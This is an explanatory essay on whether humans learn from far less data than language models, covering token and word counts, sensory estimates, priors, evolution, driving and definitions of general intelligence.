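# Human and machine data efficiency, and whether scaling or brain-inspired designs could produce general learners

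## What is being compared, and why it is disputed

Data efficiency, or sample efficiency, measures how little data a child, an animal or a computer program needs to reach a given level of performance. People become competent at language, driving or a trade from far less data than developers use to train today's AI models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the difference for language at close to a millionfold in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026). A human brain also runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI models need datacenters.

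People disagree about what these facts show. Some conclude that current models lack something basic about learning, and that making them bigger will not produce general learners, meaning systems that can become competent at almost any new task from about as much experience as a person needs. Others think the comparison is unfair to the machines, or that the difference matters little once a finished model can do the work. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a surprising amount of it comes from people using "learning" and "intelligence" to mean different things. Those differences in meaning are easier to sort out after understanding how a language model learns.

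### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set those strengths are the model's parameters, or weights, and Patel estimates that the leading models have roughly five trillion of them. The network picks up grammar and chemistry through training, without anyone writing the rules into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI's capabilities and how to manage its risks, explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, and that the model's abilities result from a very large number of these adjustments.

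The model reads text in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Its basic training task is to predict the next token. Given the words "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, say 50% to "tea", 30% to "coffee", and the rest spread thinly over the others. If the text continues with "tea", the training procedure computes an error score, called the loss, from the probability the model gave that token. For language models, the loss is normally the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so here it is −ln(0.50), or about 0.69. A probability of 2% would have given a loss of about 3.9, and a probability of 100% a loss of zero. The procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After this adjustment, the model might give "tea" 55%, for a loss of about 0.60.

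People do not need to mark this exercise, because the text supplies both the question and the answer. Developers can therefore train on any text, and they use a great deal of it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, they train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not tailored to any particular task.

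After pretraining, developers train the base model further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images or sample answers that lawyers and accountants have written for the training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely. The score may come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics and programming. According to Patel, one common method has the model make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task, so the need for data continues after pretraining.

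After the developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed. Developers sometimes update their models with more fine-tuning, and they connect them to databases of recent facts, but ordinary use, such as a long conversation, does not change the weights.

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples or instructions in its input, without any change to its weights. Learning that does change the weights is called in-weights learning. For example, a user can paste in the rules of an invented card game with a few sample hands, ask for the best move, and get a sensible one. In-context learning lasts as long as the material remains in the context window, the stretch of text that a model can take in at one time, though software can make the learning last longer by letting the model keep notes.

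*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry from December 2026, built around a freely available language model, that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The system tests each guess about the rules with a short batch of moves. It saves confirmed rules, discarded guesses and any reusable code to files, and rereads them after its context window fills up and restarts. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but the best entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, running on one graphics card for nine hours.

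### Capability, data and the speed of new learning

Two students, Ana and Ben, get the same mark in a calculus exam. Ana worked through 200 practice problems and Ben worked through 20,000. An employer who needs some integrals done has no reason to prefer either of them, but a teacher would say that Ana learns calculus more efficiently.

If Ana and Ben each had a week to learn statistics, which neither has studied, Ana's record suggests that Ana would do better. But Ben may have learned enough about solving problems in general from those 20,000 problems to now be the quicker learner. The only way to find out is to have both study statistics and compare their progress.

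A comparison of humans and machines can measure what a system can do, how much data it needed to get there, and how quickly it now learns something new. Arguments about AI often treat evidence about one of these as evidence about another. A model can win a mathematics prize without having learned mathematics efficiently. And a model trained on trillions of tokens may still pick up a new game quickly, because it learns the game from its context, using weights that training has already set.

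A model can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The *Results* scoreboard from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, shows 7.78% for the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score mostly to memory, because the official test software did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI switched on one setting that retained the reasoning and another that condensed the history when it grew too long, and the score tripled with no change to the model's weights. In one game, where no leading model on the scoreboard had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol then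 finished all six. A low score for learning can therefore reflect the test setup as well as the model, which makes it harder to judge a system's learning ability from a single number.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on which of these properties the definition rewards. There are two main families of definition.

One family of definitions looks at broad performance. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Drawing on the psychology of human ability testing, it divides cognition into ten domains, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, and the storage of new long-term memories. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total score, and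 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new memories. These scores are now out of date, but the method is typical of this family. It measures what a system can do, regardless of how much data it was trained on.

The other family looks at learning. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His formal version covers a stated range of tasks and takes account of three quantities. Priors are what the learner already has before it meets the task. Experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from anything the learner practised. Leaving out the weighting of tasks and of possible courses of training, the core of the formula is a ratio, averaged over the tasks:

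*generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)*

A learner scores highly if it has little built in, practises little, and can still handle tests very different from its practice. The same exam mark counts for less after more preparation, so Ana, who prepared less, scores higher than Ben.

Ordinary usage gives this view some support. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that in schools, people apply the word "gifted" more readily to fast learners than to students who know many facts. It also quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow's old description of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity".

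One system could satisfy the first definition and fail the second. Developers could train a model on millions of examples from every subject an educated adult knows, and it could get full marks across the ten domains. If its training left out brewing, it might still need 100,000 worked examples to reach the standard an apprentice brewer reaches in a season. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this model an AGI, but under Chollet's definition it would be highly skilled and only modestly intelligent.

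The two definitions overlap. The scale that Hendrycks and colleagues propose gives memory storage a tenth of the marks, so a system that could retain nothing new could score at most 90%. Their reasoning domain also includes working out an unstated rule from feedback. But these are short tests, of the kind psychologists give people in one sitting, and a system could pass them all and still be slow to master a whole trade.

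*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a weakness in each definition. A performance standard may be so loose that existing systems pass it trivially. A skill-acquisition standard may be so tight, and so tied to one kind of abstract puzzle, that it ends up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

Another difficulty with the learning definition is deciding where to start counting. ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI tests put Chollet's idea into practice, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It measures efficiency by counting the actions a player needs in a new game. Leading models now do very well by this measure. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Patel starts counting at the first token of pretraining,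 which makes the same model extremely inefficient. ARC Prize tries to keep this earlier training from deciding the result. Its games, as described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), avoid language and outside knowledge and draw only on "core knowledge", roughly the expectations about objects, space and number that people share from early childhood. How well this works is debatable, and ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI.

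### What the models can do in December 2026

The best current models do very hard work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported that, in testing before release, the company's newest model helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, settled two questions about black holes that physicists had left open, and produced original designs for three electronic devices, all of which worked. It also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Models also no longer fail as soon as a task is unfamiliar. When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in the spring of 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored below 1%. By 20 November, the ARC Prize scoreboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%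 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models do much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 61.3% on the previous generation of puzzles and 2.82% on the games. The open question is how the best systems learn, and what that implies about tasks that nobody has prepared them for.

### The questions to settle

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on the Wellesley College computer science site, makes the sceptical case. It grants that general intelligence has no widely accepted definition, but argues that the capacity to learn is an important part of what anyone means by the term, so a system that is bad at learning probably does not have it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to show that there is no puzzle to explain. One reader replied that the brain really does have much higher sample efficiency than existing deep networks.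 Patel believes the gap is real but doubts that it matters for every purpose, since a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

To choose between these positions, a judge needs answers to a series of questions, and the later ones lean on the earlier.

- How much data does each side take in, and in what unit? Counting words gives one answer, and counting everything a child sees and hears gives quite another.
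- How much of a person's quickness comes from evolution, and how much from years of experience with other things?
- What happens when researchers give a language model no more words than a child gets?
- Can slow training produce a fast learner? Training over many tasks can make a system better at learning new ones, a process called meta-learning, and pretraining may have this effect without anyone having planned it.
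- When people and models face the same new thing to learn, which of them needs less experience?
- Could larger models, or more computation, make up for a shortage of data?
- Have designs borrowed from the brain done any better, and on what tasks?
- How do brains and datacenters compare in energy, given that a developer trains a model once and then runs it for millions of users?
- Do current generative models lead to general intelligence if developers keep improving them, or does some further discovery stand in the way?

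## Counting the data a person and a model learn from

Language is the easiest part to count, because people and models both take it in, and a word and a token are nearly the same size. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours that makes 32,000 words a day, and over 18 years about 210 million. Patel rounds this to 200 million and compares it with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens to get a difference of "close to a million fold". Both counts are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

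### The words a person takes in

Patel assumed an hourly rate, but researchers have measured what young children hear. A child wears a small recorder, the LENA, in a vest pocket all day, and software estimates how many words adults speak nearby. According to *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year*, the recorder picks up adult speech within about ten feet, whether or not anyone is talking to the child. In *Growing Up in a Digital World*, 84 two-year-olds heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with counts ranging from 4,228 to 34,418.

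At the average rate, a child would hear 82 million words by age 13 and 113 million by 18. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar figure of under 100 million by age 13, citing 2017 work by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues. (BabyLM is a contest to train language models on about as much text as a child gets.) Patel's 32,000 words a day is close to the count for the most talkative of the 84 homes.

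These totals assume that children take in as much language each day throughout childhood as they do as toddlers. *Home-literacy environments and language development in toddlers with Down syndrome* explains that the recorder's norms come from children between 2 and 48 months old. A 13-year-old, by contrast, spends the day with teachers, friends and screens, and also reads.

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives upper and lower bounds for the uncertain number of words a person takes in by age 20. At the upper end, a child hears a million words a month, or about 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week would add roughly ten million words a year, so a keen reader could reach 400 million. At the lower end, a child hears 100,000 words a month, or only about 30 million by age 20. Frank points out that even children who have been exposed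 to much less language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### The tokens in a training set

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the size of their training sets. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller on 32 trillion. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 23.8 trillion, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion.

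Developers disclose much less about what their training text contains than about its size. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases up to August 2026. Developers adequately described data size for 37 releases, subject areas for three and languages for two. So an outsider can usually learn how many tokens a model was trained on, but not how many were, say, English prose or program code.

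The companies with the strongest models generally keep even the size of their training data secret, so Patel's "hundreds of trillions" of tokens is a guess. In a conversation with Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope suggests a way to estimate the number. A developer pays for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the finished model. Pope's rule of thumb is that the total cost is lowest when these three costs are about equal, which implies that a model is pretrained on roughly as many tokens as it later processes for users. Pope suggests traffic of hundreds of millions of tokens a second, for perhaps two months before the next version replaces the model. Even 100 million a second would come to about 500 trillion tokens over that period. That makes hundreds of trillions believable, but the traffic figure is also a guess, and Pope expects the rule to hold only roughly.

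### The ratio

The table divides three sizes of training set by four estimates of the words a person has taken in by early adulthood.

| Words a person takes in | 10 trillion tokens | 33 trillion (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Frank's lower bound) | 330,000 | 1.1 million | 6.7 million |
| 100 million (near the recorded average) | 100,000 | 330,000 | 2 million |
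| 200 million (Patel) | 50,000 | 165,000 | 1 million |
| 400 million (keen reader) | 25,000 | 83,000 | 500,000 |

If a person learns from 200 million words, Patel's own figure, a model's training set would need 200 trillion tokens to be a million times larger. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens make the ratio 165,000. For an ordinary childhood and one of the larger published training sets, a reasonable ratio is between 100,000 and 300,000. Converting words to tokens, at about 1.3 tokens per English word, lowers every ratio in the table by only roughly a quarter.

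The ratio has also grown quickly. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. That is 2,500 times Patel's 200 million words. DeepSeek's figure is 66 times GPT-3's. The amount grew over those six years because developers found more text, bought more chips and had good reasons to use both, not because models became 66 times worse at learning.

One of those reasons is the cost of running a model. A smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less, and it is cheaper to run for millions of users. Pope therefore expects developers to train on far more data than would be best if they were paying for training alone. Since a training set may contain more data than the model needed, the table probably overstates the gap between models and people, though that gap would have to shrink a great deal to disappear.

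### Adding the senses

A child who learns the word "dog" can usually see, hear and touch one. People who think counting only words is unfair to machines therefore add all sensory input to the count. Their estimates differ by a factor of about three million.

The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* gives an estimate at the top of the range. It counts 130 million light-sensitive cells in the eye, each supplying one bit ten times a second, or 1.3 billion bits a second. With hearing, touch, smell and taste, the total over 30 years is 159 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). At five bytes per token, that is 31,700 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times DeepSeek's training set. In 2024, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated a similar rate of about a billion bits a second across all the senses, which would add up to about 47 petabytes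 by age 18.

Readers replied that most of this never reaches the brain. The retina compresses the signal heavily, and estimates for the optic nerves run from one to ten million bits a second. The post's author recalculated for sight alone, using ten million bits a second and allowing for sleep, and got 157 trillion tokens over 30 years, more than 99% below the original total. At one million bits a second the answer would be about 16 trillion, half of what DeepSeek used, so whether the person or the model has more data depends on which optic nerve estimate is used.

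In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known comparison between the data a child and a model learn from. He calculated that a four-year-old has received about 1.15 petabytes through two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying ten bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is 0.02 petabytes, so the child has received more than 50 times as much data. However, DeepSeek's training set is 3.3 times larger than the one LeCun assumed. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues used recordings from guinea-pig retinas to estimate that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second, or roughly ten bits per fibre, compared with LeCun's eighty. With both changes, the child has received about twice as much data as the model.

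The essay *On the efficiency of human intelligence* calculates how much data a three-year-old would have to take in each second to match the training data of Llama 65B, which Meta trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each token is 16 bits, for a total of 22.4 trillion bits. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 47 million waking seconds by the age of three, so 474,000 bits a second would be enough. All the optic nerve estimates are well above that. The argument has become much weaker as training sets have grown, since the same calculation for DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives 11 million bits a second, slightly more than the highest estimate.

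Patel's estimate, at the bottom of the range, is that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens through all the senses from birth to adulthood. A hundred billion tokens spread over 18 years of waking life is about 260 a second, roughly as many as some models use to represent a single image. If a person takes in a hundred billion tokens, DeepSeek's model was still trained on 330 times as many.

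These estimates differ widely because they are based on measurements at different places and different ways of converting data to tokens. Suppose a child looks at a blank wall for an hour. That hour amounts to 585 gigabytes at the light-sensitive cells, at most 4.5 gigabytes at the optic nerve, and just under a million tokens at 260 tokens a second. Yet the child learns almost nothing about the wall after the first second.

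*On the efficiency of human intelligence* answers that text is redundant too, since people write about the same few subjects day after day. That is true, but text is far less redundant than the hour at the wall. By a rough estimate that goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, English carries about one bit of new information per letter, so a four-letter token holds around four bits rather than sixteen. Removing the redundancy shrinks text by a factor of about four and the hour at the wall by a factor of many thousands. The essay also suggests that redundancy helps a learner, because repetition teaches it what it can ignore. This may well be right, but it makes the number of bits an even poorer guide to how much anyone has learned.

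### Blind, deaf and deafblind people

In the highest estimate, sight supplies 153 of the 159 petabytes, so someone blind from birth would have about 4% of a sighted person's sensory data. Yet blind people do not need far more words than sighted people, and they are not much less capable. This is evidence against the idea that people need so few words because they take in so much sensory data. Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, and Patel argues from such cases that the billions of sensory tokens are not what makes people intelligent.

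Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and are just as intelligent. This example is weaker than it looks, because a deaf child in a signing family gets a full supply of language through signs. Deaf children whose families do not sign may get very little language in their early years, which can do lasting harm to their language ability, so people seem to need language much more than they need sound.

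The best-known deafblind person is Helen Keller, who lost both senses at 19 months and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Keller could see and hear for those first months, and later had a teacher who gave her nearly constant attention. People who are deafblind from birth often have other medical conditions, so comparing them with everyone else is less informative.

A deafblind child still has touch, movement and other people, but defending the sensory explanation on those grounds means accepting that a person can lose more than nine tenths of the data and stay just as intelligent. The quantity of data then can't be the explanation, even though the amount left is large. The highest estimate for touch is 4.7 petabytes over 30 years, or about 950 trillion tokens, nearly thirty times DeepSeek's training set.

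The remaining argument is that children learn from a different kind of data. A child who pushes a cup off the table has chosen a test and sees the result. Frank makes a similar point about language. Much of what children hear comes in exchanges they take part in, and adults simplify some of it for them, whereas a model in pretraining predicts text from sources it cannot question. The two-year-olds in *Growing Up in a Digital World* averaged 829 conversational turns a day, or about 300,000 a year. Sight probably helps too, though it isn't necessary. Mueller and colleagues cite work that links it to faster language learning, and they note that children learn nouns more easily than verbs, arguably because it is easier to point to the thing a noun names. Counting bits or tokens cannot show how much any of this helps.

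### Errors that distort the comparison

Some published comparisons go wrong by mixing bytes with tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are 66 terabytes at two bytes each, but 2.5 times as much, 165 terabytes, at five bytes each, which is closer to their size as ordinary text files. Tokens also vary in size from one model to another. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, fits more text into each token than the others compared in the paper, any of which would have cut the same text into more than 15 trillion.

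Repeated passes over the same data are also easy to miscount as new data. Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens include 13.7 trillion unique tokens, which the model was trained on 1.73 times on average. Our World in Data (2026) counts each example once, so 100 photographs of birds count as 100 however often a learner sees them. By that rule, the ratio of Beam's data to a person's 200 million words falls from 119,000 to about 69,000. But the human figure includes every repetition, such as rereadings of the same picture book, so a fair comparison should count repeats for both the person and the model or for neither.

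Many leading models also train on images, so a count that includes what a child sees should include those images too. Both the 23.8 trillion tokens and Patel's 200 million words also leave out practice. The token count excludes the over 100 million attempts at tasks that Beam made during reinforcement learning, and the word count excludes everything a person works through silently.

The most serious error is to compare learners that have reached different levels. Data efficiency is only meaningful at a stated level of performance, and the ratios in the table have none. They compare an 18-year-old who speaks a language or two with a model that can write in dozens of languages, program, and answer questions about tax law. The two have not learned the same amount, although the 18-year-old may still be better at many things.

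### People at the model's own task

Next-token prediction seems to allow a direct comparison, since language models train on it and people can try it too. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the web, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were right on 29% of 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text, and GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

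Some of the gap arises because people are not used to tokens, which can be fragments of words. It narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. A single guess also ignores the probabilities a model gives to all the other tokens, so in a second game 54 people saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers estimated from the answers that people do worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This estimate is rougher because some players found the scoring confusing and people are poor at stating exact probabilities.

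People wrote much better than these models even though they predicted the next token less well. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one, including each possible surname for a local official in a news story. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) notes that models may predict better partly because they can store more general knowledge than people.

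The people in the experiment never matched GPT-Neo-125M's accuracy at predicting web text, even after a lifetime of language and several hours of practice. If that accuracy is the stated level, the number of words a person needs to reach it is unknown, and possibly no number would be enough.

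## What evolution and earlier experience contribute

Evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, while an untrained network starts with random weights. Counting words only from birth leaves out this head start. By the first driving lesson, a 16-year-old also has 16 years' practice at seeing, moving and judging distances. Evolution and earlier experience both supply priors, and good priors can greatly reduce the data a learner needs.

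### How a prior saves data

Suppose you are learning a card game with a hidden rule, and you know the rule is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Each hand you play rules out half of the possibilities that remain, so 512 are left after one hand, 256 after two, and only one after ten. An observation that halves the possibilities provides one bit of evidence, so identifying one of N equally likely hypotheses takes about log₂(N) bits, which is 10 when N is 1,024.

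Suppose you have played similar games and give the right rule a probability of 1/4 from the start. If each hand rules out half of the remaining probability, you need only two hands. In general, a learner needs about −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability it first gave to the right hypothesis. A bad prior therefore increases the number of bits needed. If you start by giving the right rule one chance in a million, you need about 20 bits, twice as many as someone with no opinion. Real observations are often noisy or repetitive and supply less than a bit each, so these numbers are minimums.

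A learner that assumed nothing would hardly learn at all. Suppose a game's screen has 20 squares, each black or white, and some screens win. There are 1,048,576 possible screens, and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to divide them into winners and losers. A player who considers all these ways equally likely needs 1,048,576 bits to identify the right one, and must see every screen, because no screen gives a clue to any other. A player who assumes that winning depends on a single square being black has only 20 rules to choose from and needs fewer than five bits. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* therefore argues that fast learning depends largely on what the learner already knows or assumes, and much less on its learning algorithm.

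### Hiding the familiar cues

If priors explain why people learn quickly, people should learn more slowly when their priors no longer help. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and takes a key to a door. The researchers redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure or the shortest route to the door. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

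| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture hides where a player can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice cream for the dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Same texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
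| Plain-block objects sit among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

People took about 11 times as long on the last version as on the first. Their exploration became almost random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than blank blocks did, as the formula for a bad prior would predict.

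The researchers also gave a smaller game to a reinforcement learning program that had no knowledge of ladders or princesses. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The program needed about four million either way. Hiding the pictures' meaning therefore cut people's lead from roughly 1,300 times to 600 times, but left most of the gap in place.

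People keep many of their priors even in the hardest version in the table. They still expect things to fall and the left arrow key to move them left, and they know that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues built an even harder version that reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. The 11-fold slowdown is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of how much priors help in this game. But nobody can remove all of a person's priors, so this kind of experiment can't measure how fast people would learn without any.

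The program also had some priors. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, which Dubey and colleagues attributed to the design of its convolutional network. Such networks process similar patterns in the same way wherever they appear in an image.

### Giving a program the priors

The opposite experiment is to give a machine some of what people know. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA that starts with notions of objects, physics, agents and goals. It assumes that a game contains kinds of object, that each kind moves in a regular way, and that things happen when two objects touch. It has a list of 14 effects a touch can have, such as destroying an object or picking it up. It also assumes that a game is won or lost when the count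 of some kind of object reaches zero.

EMPA searches for the set of rules that best explains its observations. With ten kinds of object there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, but identifying one of them takes only about 125 bits of information. EMPA gives all of them equal probability at the start, so its advantage comes from the rules excluded from its search. It also gathers information efficiently by planning to bring together objects whose contact it has not yet observed. If all 14 effects are equally likely, one touch can supply nearly four bits. Once EMPA has a good set of rules, it uses them to simulate the game and plan how to win.

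The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple Atari-style games. People saw only plain blocks in randomly assigned colours, so an object's appearance gave no clue to what it did, yet they typically learned a game within several hundred actions. The researchers scored each player by multiplying the share of levels won by the number of levels won per action. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and ahead of them on about two thirds. A standard deep reinforcement learning program, starting from random weights, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

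One reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objected that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so it can't explain why deep networks need so much data. Another replied that EMPA is evidence about people. If a well-known inference method learns as fast as people once it has good priors, then people may owe much of their speed to priors rather than to a better way of learning.

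EMPA had help that people don't get, though, so it is easy to read too much into the result. It received a list of objects and their positions, while a person has to find the objects on a screen. The games' designers also used the same description language as EMPA's hypotheses, so those hypotheses nearly always included the right answer. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in surroundings that match its assumptions less closely. They also found that priors about rules were not enough by themselves, because EMPA failed badly on many games when they replaced its planned exploration with mostly random moves.

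### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of human data efficiency, and it shows how much the comparison with machines depends on when we start counting a learner's experience. A learner who practises for 20 to 30 hours at an average of 25 miles an hour covers 500 to 750 miles. The robotaxi company Waymo has passed 300 million autonomous miles, according to its parent company's chief executive (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). That is 400,000 to 600,000 times the learner's distance.

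Patel accepts that a teenager's earlier life should count too, but argues that this still leaves a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 16 waking hours a day, a 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. Driving 300 million miles at 25 miles an hour takes 12 million hours, which is only about 130 times as long. The gap reaches Patel's range only if simulated driving is counted as well. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles, and driving 20 billion miles at the same speed would take about 8,600 times the teenager's waking hours.

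Mileage also overstates how much data the system needed. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when its cars had driven roughly 20 million miles on public roads, so they drove most of the 300 million miles after they could already drive without a human driver. The two learners also differ in skill. Newly licensed teenagers crash unusually often, while Waymo reports that its cars already make roads safer where they operate. However, Waymo's cars have laser sensors, radar and detailed maps that a teenager lacks. Waymo calls the maps a powerful "prior".

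The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with Waymo's training data, but thinks the example still counts against current algorithms. He argues that no known general learning algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person if it were given the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. If one could, somebody would have used it already, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

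*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that such a model might be too big for a car's computer, and gives a 60% chance to a more modest proposal, a much larger version of an existing program that learns a simulator of its surroundings and plans inside it. With about two years of varied driving, this program might learn to drive as well as a person. But if the car never stops, two years is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times the learner's 30 hours. The reply also concedes much of Byrnes's point by agreeing that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

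Byrnes's argument relies on nobody having done something, and it is hard to know how seriously anyone has tried. Earlier experience of things other than driving already helps machines drive. Waymo uses models trained on both images and language to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer giving hand signals at a crash, though it still needs a great deal of driving data.

### What fits in a genome

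People who think comparisons of human and machine data efficiency are unfair to machines often describe evolution as a person's pretraining. On this view, a child's ancestors did the slow learning over hundreds of millions of years, and the child only has to fine-tune the result.

However, each generation passes on very little information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to store, so the whole genome is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (Patel writes 3GB, which is roughly the size if each base pair is stored as a full byte.) Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. Patel estimates that the leading models have five trillion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the size of the genome. The brain has something like 100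 trillion connections, so the genome has about one bit for every 16,000 of them.

Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a pretrained model's weights. A person has to learn nearly all the detail during life, including every word of every language they speak. Ancestors' experience also shouldn't be added to a child's data, since the child inherits only what the genome retained. A language model's closest equivalent to a genome is the code that sets up the network and its training. Researchers refined that code over many earlier training runs, but nobody counts those runs as part of the model's data.

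But a small prior can still save a lot of data. EMPA's 14 effects, together with a few other assumptions and a good planner, made it hundreds or thousands of times more data-efficient than the deep learning program on most of the games. A genome can't list the strength of each connection in the brain, but it can contain a rule that applies to billions of them, such as connecting each cell to its neighbours in the next layer. It can also encode some complete skills, such as a newborn foal's ability to stand and walk within a few hours.

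Researchers disagree about what the human genome mainly supplies. According to Frank, infants may have innate "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or the brain's structure may constrain learning so that this knowledge develops quickly. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants as young as two months expect an object to move as a connected whole. Infants start to group things by similarity at three to five months, and they recognize individual objects rapidly only at 18 to 24 months. People playing the game also struggled most when they couldn't use the earliest of these abilities. This fits the idea of core knowledge, but a two-month-old has already had hundreds of waking hours to learn about objects.

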